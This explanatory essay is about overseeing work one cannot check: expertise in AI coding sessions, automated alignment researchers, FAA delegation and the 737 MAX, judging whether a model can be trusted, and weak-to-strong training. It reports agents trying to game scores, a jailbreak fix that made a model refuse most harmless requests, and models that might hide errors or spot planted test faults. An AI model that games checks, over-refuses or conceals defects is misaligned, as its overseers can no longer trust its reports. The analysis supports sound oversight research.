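Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of work experts do. After controlling for the task, the occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 40% more actions and 60% more output over the four steps from novice to expert.

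### Whether the rating partly measures success

The link between expertise and success may be partly circular. The model that rated users' expertise also had access to how the session went, and may have rated users higher when it went smoothly. It based its ratings on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude the user. A session in which Claude keeps having to correct the user is probably also going badly, so a low expertise rating may partly reflect the session's failure.

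Requests for verification create another overlap between the measures of expertise and success. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests supply the evidence that verified success requires. If two users end up with equally good software, only the one who asked for tests might count as a verified success. This can't explain the whole pattern, because novices also did worse on partial success, which needs no such evidence. Corrections create a bias in the other direction, because a user who corrects Claude looks more expert, but Anthropic counts pushback from the user as a sign of failure.

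Anthropic could not see what happened to the software afterwards, and transcripts may make the work look more successful than it was. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of a public collection of coding sessions, a model rated 87.5% of sessions 50 or higher for success. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions by Baumann and colleagues, who found that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final saved versions. Developers also discard code after trying out an idea, so this figure is not a success rate. But it depends on what people did with the code, so a model's overly favorable reading of a transcript cannot inflate it.

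A better study would rate expertise from the user's first message alone, before anything had gone right or wrong, and then check whether people still used the software a month later. Some existing evidence uses work experience instead of rating expertise from transcripts. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of research on developers, reports that each additional standard deviation of work experience made developers 1.6 percentage points more likely to send planning messages before asking for code. Developers who planned first also accepted more of the agent's output. However, the effect of experience was small, and developers sometimes accept code that is wrong.

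### Whether it helps to know how to code

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su of ETH Zurich avoided the circularity by testing people's knowledge separately. They asked 100 students to create small web applications by describing them to an AI agent, without seeing the code. The students explored finished samples, such as a meal planner, and then tried to get the agent to reproduce or extend them. They also took tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept. One of the researchers scored the applications without knowing who had made them.

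Computer-science knowledge was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Writing skill had a correlation of 0.29. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing, and the writing result could be due to chance. Together, the two skills accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

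Students who said they used AI more often did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.26. Weaker writers may use AI more, so this doesn't show that using it does harm. How often people use AI is also a poor measure of how well they use it. Still, the frequent users had no visible advantage, so coding knowledge mattered more than familiarity with AI in this study.

This can be reconciled with Anthropic's finding that software workers had only a small lead, because the studies compared different things. In Zurich everyone worked on the same everyday subjects, so knowing the subject gave nobody much of an advantage. Claude Code users bring their own problems, and a lawyer who uses it to search contracts for missing clauses already knows contracts. Lawyers who choose to use a coding tool probably know more about software than most lawyers do, so we can't infer from Anthropic's figures how the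 average lawyer would do. The Zurich study doesn't cover complete beginners, since every participant had taken an introductory computer-science course.

The Zurich researchers also withheld written instructions, because students could have pasted them straight into the agent, so the students had to work out the requirements themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) instead gave students a written list of requirements for a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn. Some of the 54 students whose results they analysed used an agent that edited the code for them. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to do most of the coding themselves.

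Coding background predicted how well the game met the requirements among students with the chatbot, but not among those with the agent. Together with the Zurich results, this suggests that coding knowledge helps people work out the requirements, and matters less once someone has written them down and an agent can do the coding. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments used different tasks and models. In addition, nearly everyone with the agent scored highly, which left little room for background to make a difference.

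Balepur and colleagues found that students who used a coding agent produced better programs than those who used a chatbot, but knew much less about their own code. In both groups, students with stronger coding backgrounds understood their code better. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. Agent users did not do much better at this, despite their better starting programs. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. An overseer who can direct the first version may therefore still depend on the agent for every later change.

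### When agents choose the research method

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that chose their own methods over a much longer period. The agents looked for ways to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In an earlier experiment, in April, agents had worked on the problem of training strong models on weak supervisors' answers.

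People set the goal and the criteria for meeting it. They defined each behaviour, chose three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for it, and read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting the benchmark. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If a method raises a model's score from 0.5 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1, it has closed 0.3 of the 0.5 gap, or 60%.

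The researchers combined these results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 45%. Methods also had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so that they could not fix a behaviour by damaging the model's general abilities.

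People also set some limits on method. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, chose training methods and data, and shared their results. A few tried to game the scores, but none of the winning methods came from doing so.

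The share of the gap that the winning methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not known about.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average of six people's proposals. When Anthropic compared the best method with the best proposal, the agents led by only 20%.

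The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each behaviour. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly due to luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents.

The researchers tested the value of advice more directly by starting thirty runs from a human idea and thirty from the agents' own choices. Both sets did about equally well. For jailbreaks, they also gave five agents five different human ideas. This widened the search at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the results were no better.

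So advice on method did not help, even when it came from people who knew the field. However, the agents could drop an idea after giving it a fair trial, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage an overseer does by insisting on a bad method. The agents had also read much of what the researchers would have drawn on. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were variations on one approach, which trains a model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

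The agents may therefore have gained human knowledge of methods from published papers. When the researchers removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though each figure comes from a single run.

Changing the acceptance conditions could make a much bigger difference. One team of agents had a single benchmark as its target for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on another, but only 2% on a third, and it made the model worse on a fourth. With a single benchmark for jailbreaks, agents could score well by making the model refuse almost everything. In the worst case, the model helped with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this and ruled such methods out by requiring the model to help with at least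 58% of those requests.

Their protection of the models' general abilities was weaker. A method failed only if it caused a drop too large to be explained by chance, which meant about 11 to 13 points with 200 or 300 questions in each test. All ten winning methods passed, although they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Someone who read only that the methods passed might think they did no harm.

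In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on a broad safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker system can evidently find a good way to train a stronger one when someone else defines success. But the two models were close in competence, scoring 156 and 158 on the index of general capability the researchers used.

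The problems in this study suited the agents, because people already had ways to measure them. The people who wrote the acceptance conditions also knew the field well. For overseers like these, the results suggest spending less time proposing methods and more time defining success. The results don't show whether someone without that knowledge could have written the conditions.

### A requirement the client did not know to state

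Suppose an accountant at a wholesaler, who can't code, asks an agent for a program to charge late fees. The goal is to stop spending a day each month working them out by hand. The business rule is that at the end of the month, every invoice more than 30 days overdue gets a 2% fee. The acceptance condition is that the program, when run on the March accounts, produces the same 40 fees that the accountant calculated by hand, to the cent. The agent chooses the method, including the programming language and the order of the steps.

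The program gets all 40 fees right. At the end of April, it loses its connection after adding 25 fees. When a clerk restarts it, it starts from the top and charges those 25 customers twice. An experienced programmer would probably have required that running the program twice have the same effect as running it once. The accountant didn't think of this because someone adding fees by hand would usually notice a fee already on an invoice and not add another.

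Testing the program on January and February as well would have exposed the fault only if a run had happened to stop halfway. The accountant could have caught it by applying a rule from their own field. After every run, the month's late fees must equal 2% of the overdue invoices. If those invoices come to €150,000, the fees should be €3,000, so an accountant who sees €4,800 knows something is wrong before any bills go out. The accountant doesn't need to have thought of restarts, and the same check would catch a skipped invoice or a misplaced decimal point.

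The accountant can also ask the agent what the March test leaves out, and have it put each point as a question about the business. Many accountants could not answer "Should the program be idempotent?", but they could easily answer "If the program stops halfway, is it acceptable for a customer to pay twice?" A good human contractor would probably raise the matter unprompted, having seen other clients' programs fail. An agent may build in the safeguard without saying so, but the accountant can't tell from the March results whether it has.

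Developers who use coding agents mostly refine their requests as they go along, according to Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions (cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*). In *SWE-chat*, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and carefully corrects what the agent produces. Users who work this way have less need to foresee every requirement, as long as they can see what is wrong with the agent's work.

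But suppose the program also saves a list of customers and their debts in a file that anyone on the internet can open. The fees are right, the totals agree, and the accountant has no reason to look for such a file. This is a silent defect, an error that passes every check the overseer sees. Unless the agent mentions it, the accountant will probably need help from someone who knows how software leaks data to find it.

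## Judging the people when the work cannot be judged

Suppose the accountant hires a security specialist to look for files that the program leaves open to the internet. The accountant can't check the specialist's work any better than the agent's, but can ask who else has hired the specialist and whether those clients later had a leak. Regulators of complex technology do something similar on a larger scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new airliner model is safe, although its staff lack the expertise to design one.

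In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), the sociologist John Downer argues that the FAA copes by assessing the people and organisations that build aeroplanes instead of the aeroplanes themselves. He calls this second-order regulation. The FAA has not always been open about it. In 1990 one of its managers told a conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety", but after a crash in 1996 the head of the agency told the Senate that when the FAA called an airline safe, it was safe, with no grey area.

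### Firing birds into an engine

A jet engine has to survive sucking in birds. To test this, engineers run an engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Engines are too expensive to destroy in large numbers, so the FAA wants each test to reproduce the worst strike an engine might face. Its rules set the number, weight and speed of the birds, and require them to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable.

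To follow that last rule, someone has to know where the engine is most vulnerable. In most modern engines, that is the front edge of a fan blade. But a heavier or faster bird changes the size of the slice each blade cuts, which can move the weak point to the blade's root. In some designs, the main danger is a blade twisting and hitting the one behind it. Engineers therefore have to work out how the blades are likely to break before they can say which test is hardest.

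They also disagree about the bird's speed. The rules set it at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner taking off or landing, when most strikes happen. Airliners may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so some critics want a faster test. The FAA replies that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots a blade is more likely to take a heavy slice of bird at the worst angle of impact. The Air Line Pilots Association doubts that anyone has proved this. A regulator who doesn't know how fan blades fracture can't tell who is right, and would need the same knowledge to write a better rule.

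The rules are still useful because they keep out an engine that shatters at 200 knots, regardless of what people think about 250. But passing the tests doesn't show that an engine is safe. According to Downer, most people in the industry acknowledge that an aircraft that complies with all the rules and passes all its tests may still be dangerous.

### Deputising the manufacturer's engineers

The FAA gets the knowledge it lacks from designees, who are employed and paid by the manufacturer but have authority to oversee tests, calculations and designs on the FAA's behalf. Congress first allowed this in the 1920s. A designated engineer typically has 15 to 20 years' experience and a key technical job on the aircraft being assessed. In the arrangement Downer describes, manufacturers usually nominated the candidates. The FAA reviewed their qualifications, experience and job performance, then chose,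 trained and supervised the designees.

In principle, designees handled routine work while the FAA wrote the standards, designed the tests and made the final decision. This became harder as aircraft grew more complex. In 1989 the FAA reviewed its certification of the computerised flight management system on Boeing's 747-400 and found that its staff didn't know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or check that Boeing had met them. The FAA relied most on Boeing in the areas where it was least able to notice a mistake. The branches responsible for advanced computers had delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of the test plans, while those dealing with more familiar matters, such as the aircraft's structure, had delegated least.

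Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees in the FAA's two main branches rose by 330%, while its certification staff grew by 31%. The ratio rose from about 3 designees per certification employee to 11, and to more than 30 in some sections. By 1993, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), estimated that designees were doing 90% to 95% of the regulatory work.

Downer argues that even unlimited money would not have solved the problem, because the necessary tacit knowledge comes from working closely on the aircraft. This may be too strong, since the FAA identified 23 technical areas in which it needed its own specialists but filled only eight posts, and so never learned what a full team could do. Such a team would still have had to keep up with new designs, and Collins's mistake about gravity gradients shows how easily an informed outsider falls behind.

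The FAA also has a harder task than most regulators who rely on firms to police themselves. A health inspector can't visit every burger restaurant, but can visit a few and judge their kitchens without help. FAA staff who didn't understand the 747-400's computers would have learned little by inspecting a sample of them.

### What a regulator can learn about people

A regulator who wants to judge engineers must first find out whose opinion counts. Sociologists of science use the term "core set" for the small group of specialists who actively work to settle a technical question. Recognising this group is easier than joining it. Anyone familiar with epidemiology in the 1970s would have known that epidemiologists agreed smoking caused lung cancer, even without being able to analyse the data.

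The regulator can then look at each candidate's record. Qualifications and past projects are fairly easy to check, but they mainly show competence. Integrity is harder to assess. One aviation engineer warned Downer about people who understand the technology but "value career progression above all else". The best evidence is probably how someone behaved when honesty had a downside, for example when reporting a fault meant delaying a delivery.

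Colleagues often know about such occasions, so a regulator also needs to learn how engineers regard one another. Designees give the FAA access to gossip among aircraft designers, including who is careful and who has doubts about a particular system. Knowledge of this kind led physicists to ignore Weber's respectable-looking paper. Downer concedes that gossip is neither objective nor verifiable, but says that regulators rely on it heavily.

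A company's good reputation may not hold for all its teams. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence described finding teams fit for safety-critical work in the same organisation as teams that "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". A reputation may also not last if key people leave. A regulator in the oil industry asked contractors to consult the regulator before replacing such people.

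Throughout the design process, the FAA listens for serious doubts among engineers whom others respect, and tries to tell these from everyday disagreement. If it finds none, it vouches for the engineers' judgement to the public. The FAA has the independence that the engineers lack, but not their knowledge. In 1998 the US National Research Council recommended that the FAA put its engineering resources into assessing the competence and integrity of design organisations, rather than looking for problems in particular designs.

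A regulator who relies on a profession's judgement also tends to adopt its idea of what matters. The FAA has treated a safe aeroplane as one that doesn't crash, a view that better information about which engineers are honest would not have corrected. Yet about 80% of US airline accidents are survivable, meaning the impact alone need not kill the people on board, and by some estimates fire, smoke and fumes cause about three-quarters of the deaths in those accidents. Campaigners have long wanted smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats, but airlines dislike the cost and the effect on passengers. Downer argues that the FAA can't push for these measures without giving up its own definition of safety.

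### Whether the regulator works for the industry

In the 1970s, economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago developed the theory of regulatory capture, in which powerful industries come to dominate the agencies that regulate them, often because the agencies depend on the industry for information. The designee system looks like a clear case, since each designee answers to the FAA but the manufacturer pays their salary.

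Several official reviews dismissed this worry on the grounds that manufacturers and regulators both want safe aircraft. The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that aviation is unusual in this respect, because its victims are "neither hidden, random, nor delayed" and can include influential people. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the DC-10 airliner gained a reputation as unsafe, though Downer considers that reputation statistically questionable. Airlines cancelled their options to buy it, few bought its successor, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Engineers also know that their families will fly on the aircraft they design.

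Downer finds this persuasive but incomplete. A manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new model, which could affect how much risk it accepts, and people who helped build a system are poor judges of it. If self-interest were enough, nobody would need certification. Downer still considers the dispute largely moot, because the FAA would depend on the manufacturers' knowledge however it organised the relationship. But that dependence does not settle who picks the designees, what they must report and who can punish them for reporting it. All of these mattered in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

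### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

By then the FAA had stepped further back. Under a scheme it created in 2005 and fully implemented by 2009, it authorises a whole company, which selects the employees who act for the regulator. A former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, writing in Skift (2013), saw this as a slide towards self-certification. 5clpp's *Regulatory Capture at the FAA* quotes a 2006 GAO warning that the scheme would "remove FAA from direct oversight of the individuals performing the delegated activities". The FAA now had to rely on Boeing's judgement of its own staff, so the MAX is not a clean test of the system Downer described.

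The MAX was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

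The fullest account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that these included the plans containing MCAS. By March 2017, when the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated all 91, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The table combines the House investigation with The Columbian's account of the inspector general's timeline.

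| When | What people at Boeing knew or did | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic | Investigators found no sign that any of the four designees who knew about it told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | A brief presentation with limited details; a designee had agreed to the plan |
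| 2015–2016 | Designees asked about failure of the single sensor and about MCAS activating repeatedly | The designee who raised concerns in 2016 did not pass them on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS, then asked to remove it from the pilots' manual | FAA test pilots learned of the extra power, but the official who approved the removal did not |

Little of this required a deep understanding of aircraft design. FAA staff could have understood that one broken sensor might push the nose down, or that a pilot had needed more than 10 seconds when Boeing assumed four. They needed insiders to tell them which of thousands of details deserved attention. Some insiders were competent enough to notice the right details, and they raised them inside Boeing. The House committee found that designees had withheld important information partly because no rule required them to share it.

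In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who replied also perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A regulator could therefore have chosen honest, capable people who still did not report problems.

### What the inquiries concluded

The House committee's staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that the industry had captured. The best evidence of capture comes from cases where the FAA did have the relevant knowledge. Its specialists objected to how the MAX's rudder cables were protected and to a lightning safeguard on the Boeing 787, and FAA managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. A competence gap doesn't explain those decisions. In a survey of the FAA's certification service, 56% of employees thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

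A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable. Its report for the Department of Transportation (2020) began with the excellent safety record of US aviation and called for a balance between too much regulation and too little. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while designees did most of the certification work. But pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to that record, and it leaves out both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines.

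The department's inspector general, DOT OIG, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. The auditors also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give its designees enough independence. Following the process was therefore no better a guarantee than following the bird-strike rules.

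The shared interest in safety was real, since the crashes led regulators around the world to ground Boeing's best-selling aircraft. But an interest in avoiding crashes gives a company little reason to act on a risk it has persuaded itself is remote. Boeing's decision-makers expected pilots to cope with a fault in MCAS, while the cost of extra training and delay was certain and immediate.

A company can also influence tests that the regulator runs itself. A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry later found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

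### Where delegation stands in 2026

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act required the FAA to approve new designees at companies that design aircraft, banned managers from interfering with designees' work, and required manufacturers to disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It thus restored some direct judgement of individuals and gave the FAA a right to information that Boeing's designees had been free to withhold.

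The Act also set up an expert panel, which held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* reports the panel's finding that Boeing had reorganised the management of its designees, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a designee through salary, or through the ranking used to decide whom to furlough first. The panel finished its work in February 2024, a month after a fuselage panel blew off a MAX in flight. That accident drew attention to Boeing's factories, and in October the DOT inspector general's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective.

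The FAA has since returned some of Boeing's powers. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that it and Boeing had reported similar production quality, and that Boeing could again certify all its new MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency also raised the limit on MAX production from 38 a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

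The alternating weeks were a sensible way to test Boeing's inspectors against the FAA's own. But Boeing knew whose turn it was, and both sets of inspectors may have missed the same faults. The comparison also provides little evidence about new designs. The FAA still delegates after the crashes, but it now does more of the work on new designs itself and directly checks more of the systems where a dangerous mistake is most likely to go unnoticed. When it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other novel or safety-critical systems.

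### Trusting an AI developer

Companies that build AI systems consist of people, so regulators can study them much as they study aircraft manufacturers. A regulator could ask who has the power to stop a release, whether that person has ever used it, and how accurate the company's past safety claims have been. The MAX case suggests that regulators should pay particular attention to the staff who test for dangers. They could ask whether those employees' pay and promotion depend on managers who want to launch the product, and whether the employees must report serious concerns to the regulator or may tell only those managers.

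However, the developer's engineers may not have the knowledge that the regulator lacks. Engineers who design a fan blade can usually explain its shape, but a model acquires most of its abilities in training, and the people who trained it can only partly explain why it gives a particular answer. They still know things an outsider does not, such as which data they used and which tests the model failed. Airliners also change slowly enough for regulators to learn from the service records of earlier designs, as *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) explains, whereas AI developers replace their models often.

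The shared interest in safety may be weaker too. A chatbot that gives slightly bad financial advice to a million people does a lot of harm, but the victims may never find out, let alone learn that others lost money too. Perrow's conditions fit better when an AI system causes a sudden, public disaster. Developers therefore have stronger commercial reasons to prevent such disasters than to prevent small errors that users can't see.

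### Trusting a model

Trusting a developer isn't enough reason to trust its model. An honest company can train a model that misleads its users, just as a careful employer can hire a dishonest accountant. And most of the usual reasons to expect honest work from a person don't apply to a model.

| What keeps a human designee honest | Whether it applies to a model | What might partly replace it |
|---|---|---|
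| Pay and career | No, though training rewards some behaviour over other behaviour | Rewards for admitting mistakes, where raters can recognise them |
| Legal liability | No; any liability falls on people and companies | Making the developer or user pay for harm |
| The respect of colleagues | No professional community whose respect it can lose | Review by people or by different models |
| Flying on the aircraft, or having family who do | No | Nothing obvious |
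| Conscience and professional pride | Uncertain, though training may produce stable habits that resemble them | Tests of how it behaves in many situations |

Some of these differences favour the model, which has no job or income to lose and so may report a fault that a frightened employee would hide. But the developer can retrain the model, which gives it more direct control than any manager has over an engineer. If a company used its own model to certify its products, that designee would be less independent than Boeing's, unless someone outside the company controlled the model's training and instructions.

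Punishment also works differently on models than on people. The prospect of a fine can deter an engineer even if nobody ever imposes one. Retraining can change how a model behaves after an error, but only if someone notices the error. The model also has no reputation to lose if a defect comes to light years later.

An overseer can build a model's track record much faster than a person's, since thousands of copies can attempt the same task in a day. But that record applies only to one version of the model doing one kind of work. If the developer updates the model without telling its customers, the customers are in the position the oil regulator wanted to avoid, where a new person takes over a key job and the regulator has no chance to object.

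### Signs of character that a model can imitate

People judge whom to trust partly by how others behave, and a model can easily produce much of that behaviour. It can apologise, express doubt, cite professional standards, refuse an obviously improper request and volunteer a small mistake. It was trained on a great deal of text by conscientious people, and raters are likely to reward it for sounding like them. Such behaviour is weak evidence of honesty because a model could do all this while leaving a serious error unmentioned, though this doesn't show that models are dishonest.

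How strongly a sign indicates trustworthiness depends on how often untrustworthy people or systems also show it. Suppose an overseer thinks a contractor is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90% of careful contractors would admit a small mistake and only 30% of careless ones would, an admission raises the chance that the contractor is careful from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the overseer is instead judging a model, with the same starting chance, and training has taught careless models to admit small mistakes as often as careful ones do, an admission leaves the chance at 50%.

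The most convincing signs that a person can be trusted are usually actions that put something they value at risk. An engineer who holds up a delivery to report a fault risks a bonus and the goodwill of colleagues, and someone who cared only about promotion would be less likely to do it. A model that writes the same warning risks nothing comparable. A model's promise to welcome inspection is also weak evidence, because the model loses nothing if the inspection goes badly.

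An overseer can learn more from what a model does when honesty conflicts with the result its training rewards than from how it talks. The accountant could ask the security specialist to put a leak into a copy of the late-fee program, then tell the agent to finish the job and see whether it reports the leak, even though reporting it means it can't declare the work complete. Repeating this with different faults would give the accountant a record of the agent's conduct, but that record would be misleading if the agent could tell which faults were planted.

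## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's answers

The accountant can plant faults in a program to find out how an agent behaves, but this doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Developers can change a model's behaviour through training, although the people who supply the training answers may know less about the task than the model does. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of those people. Most later work builds on their experiment.

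### The 2023 experiment

The experiment needs a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels. It becomes a mediocre judge, the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels a new set of questions and gets many of them wrong.
3. The researchers train a large model, the student, on those labels without marking the wrong ones.
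4. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

They then test all three models on fresh questions and compute the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the wrong labels did not lower its accuracy. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

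Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The table shows the results for ordinary training and for the best remedy the researchers found for each task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
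| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Letting the student first read the conversations without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

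Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but no remedy worked on every task. In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some trained by much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

Training on a weak supervisor's labels worked worst on the task closest to real oversight, where it produced poor reward models. Reward models predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for models far more capable than people.

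### Why a student can do better than its teacher

The large model has already learned much of what it needs. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare it to a person learning Italian who already speaks Spanish and French, and so finds the task easier than someone who speaks only English. A model trained on a great deal of scientific text may already represent the difference between true and false answers, so the labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction to use.

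The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes also matters. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, the rule "accept the true answers" agrees with 70% of the labels, and no other rule will do better on new questions. But if the supervisor's only mistake was to reject every true answer of more than 100 words, the rule "accept the true answers if they are short" agrees with every label. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so a student that can tell long answers from short ones will tend to learn the wrong rule.

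Burns and colleagues tested this by comparing sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. In one test, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's judgements, and it barely improved on them. With equally inaccurate labels whose mistakes were random, the student did much better than its labels. In another test, the researchers mislabelled the longest questions, and students learned this error much faster than they learned a weak model's usual mistakes.

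They also made imitation as easy as possible by adding the weak supervisor's opinion to the end of every question. PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence method, which had reached about 0.8 on the original questions, PGR averaged only about 0.05.

Students in the main experiment often learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. On language questions, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that point required checking the student against correct answers.

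Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging. But language models learn from human writing, so they may predict human mistakes far more easily than a small model's. They may also have seen many of the test questions, or similar ones, in that writing, which would make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out. An experiment with images partly addresses this second concern. The student had learned from unlabeled images, and it still scored 64.2% after training on labels from a supervisor that scored 56.6%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 0.42.

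### Letting the student overrule the supervisor

The confidence method replaces each weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's own answer. The student's share rises early in training to as much as 75%. At that share, if the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct and the student favours "correct", which counts as 100%, the new target is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100%, or 80%. Training on this target strengthens the student's disagreement with the supervisor, whereas ordinary training would push the student towards the supervisor's 20%.

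This method works well when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong. But it also reduces the supervisor's influence, and with a share of 100% the student would ignore the labels altogether. That would be a problem if the student confidently answered a different question from the one the supervisor meant, such as whether an answer sounded helpful instead of whether it was true. The method did little or made things worse on some language tasks, including cases where supervisor and student were close in ability.

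### A limit on the student's error

Charikar and colleagues proved a simple relationship for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

Each of these is an average of squared differences. The supervisor's error compares its answers with the truth, and the disagreement compares the student's answers with the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

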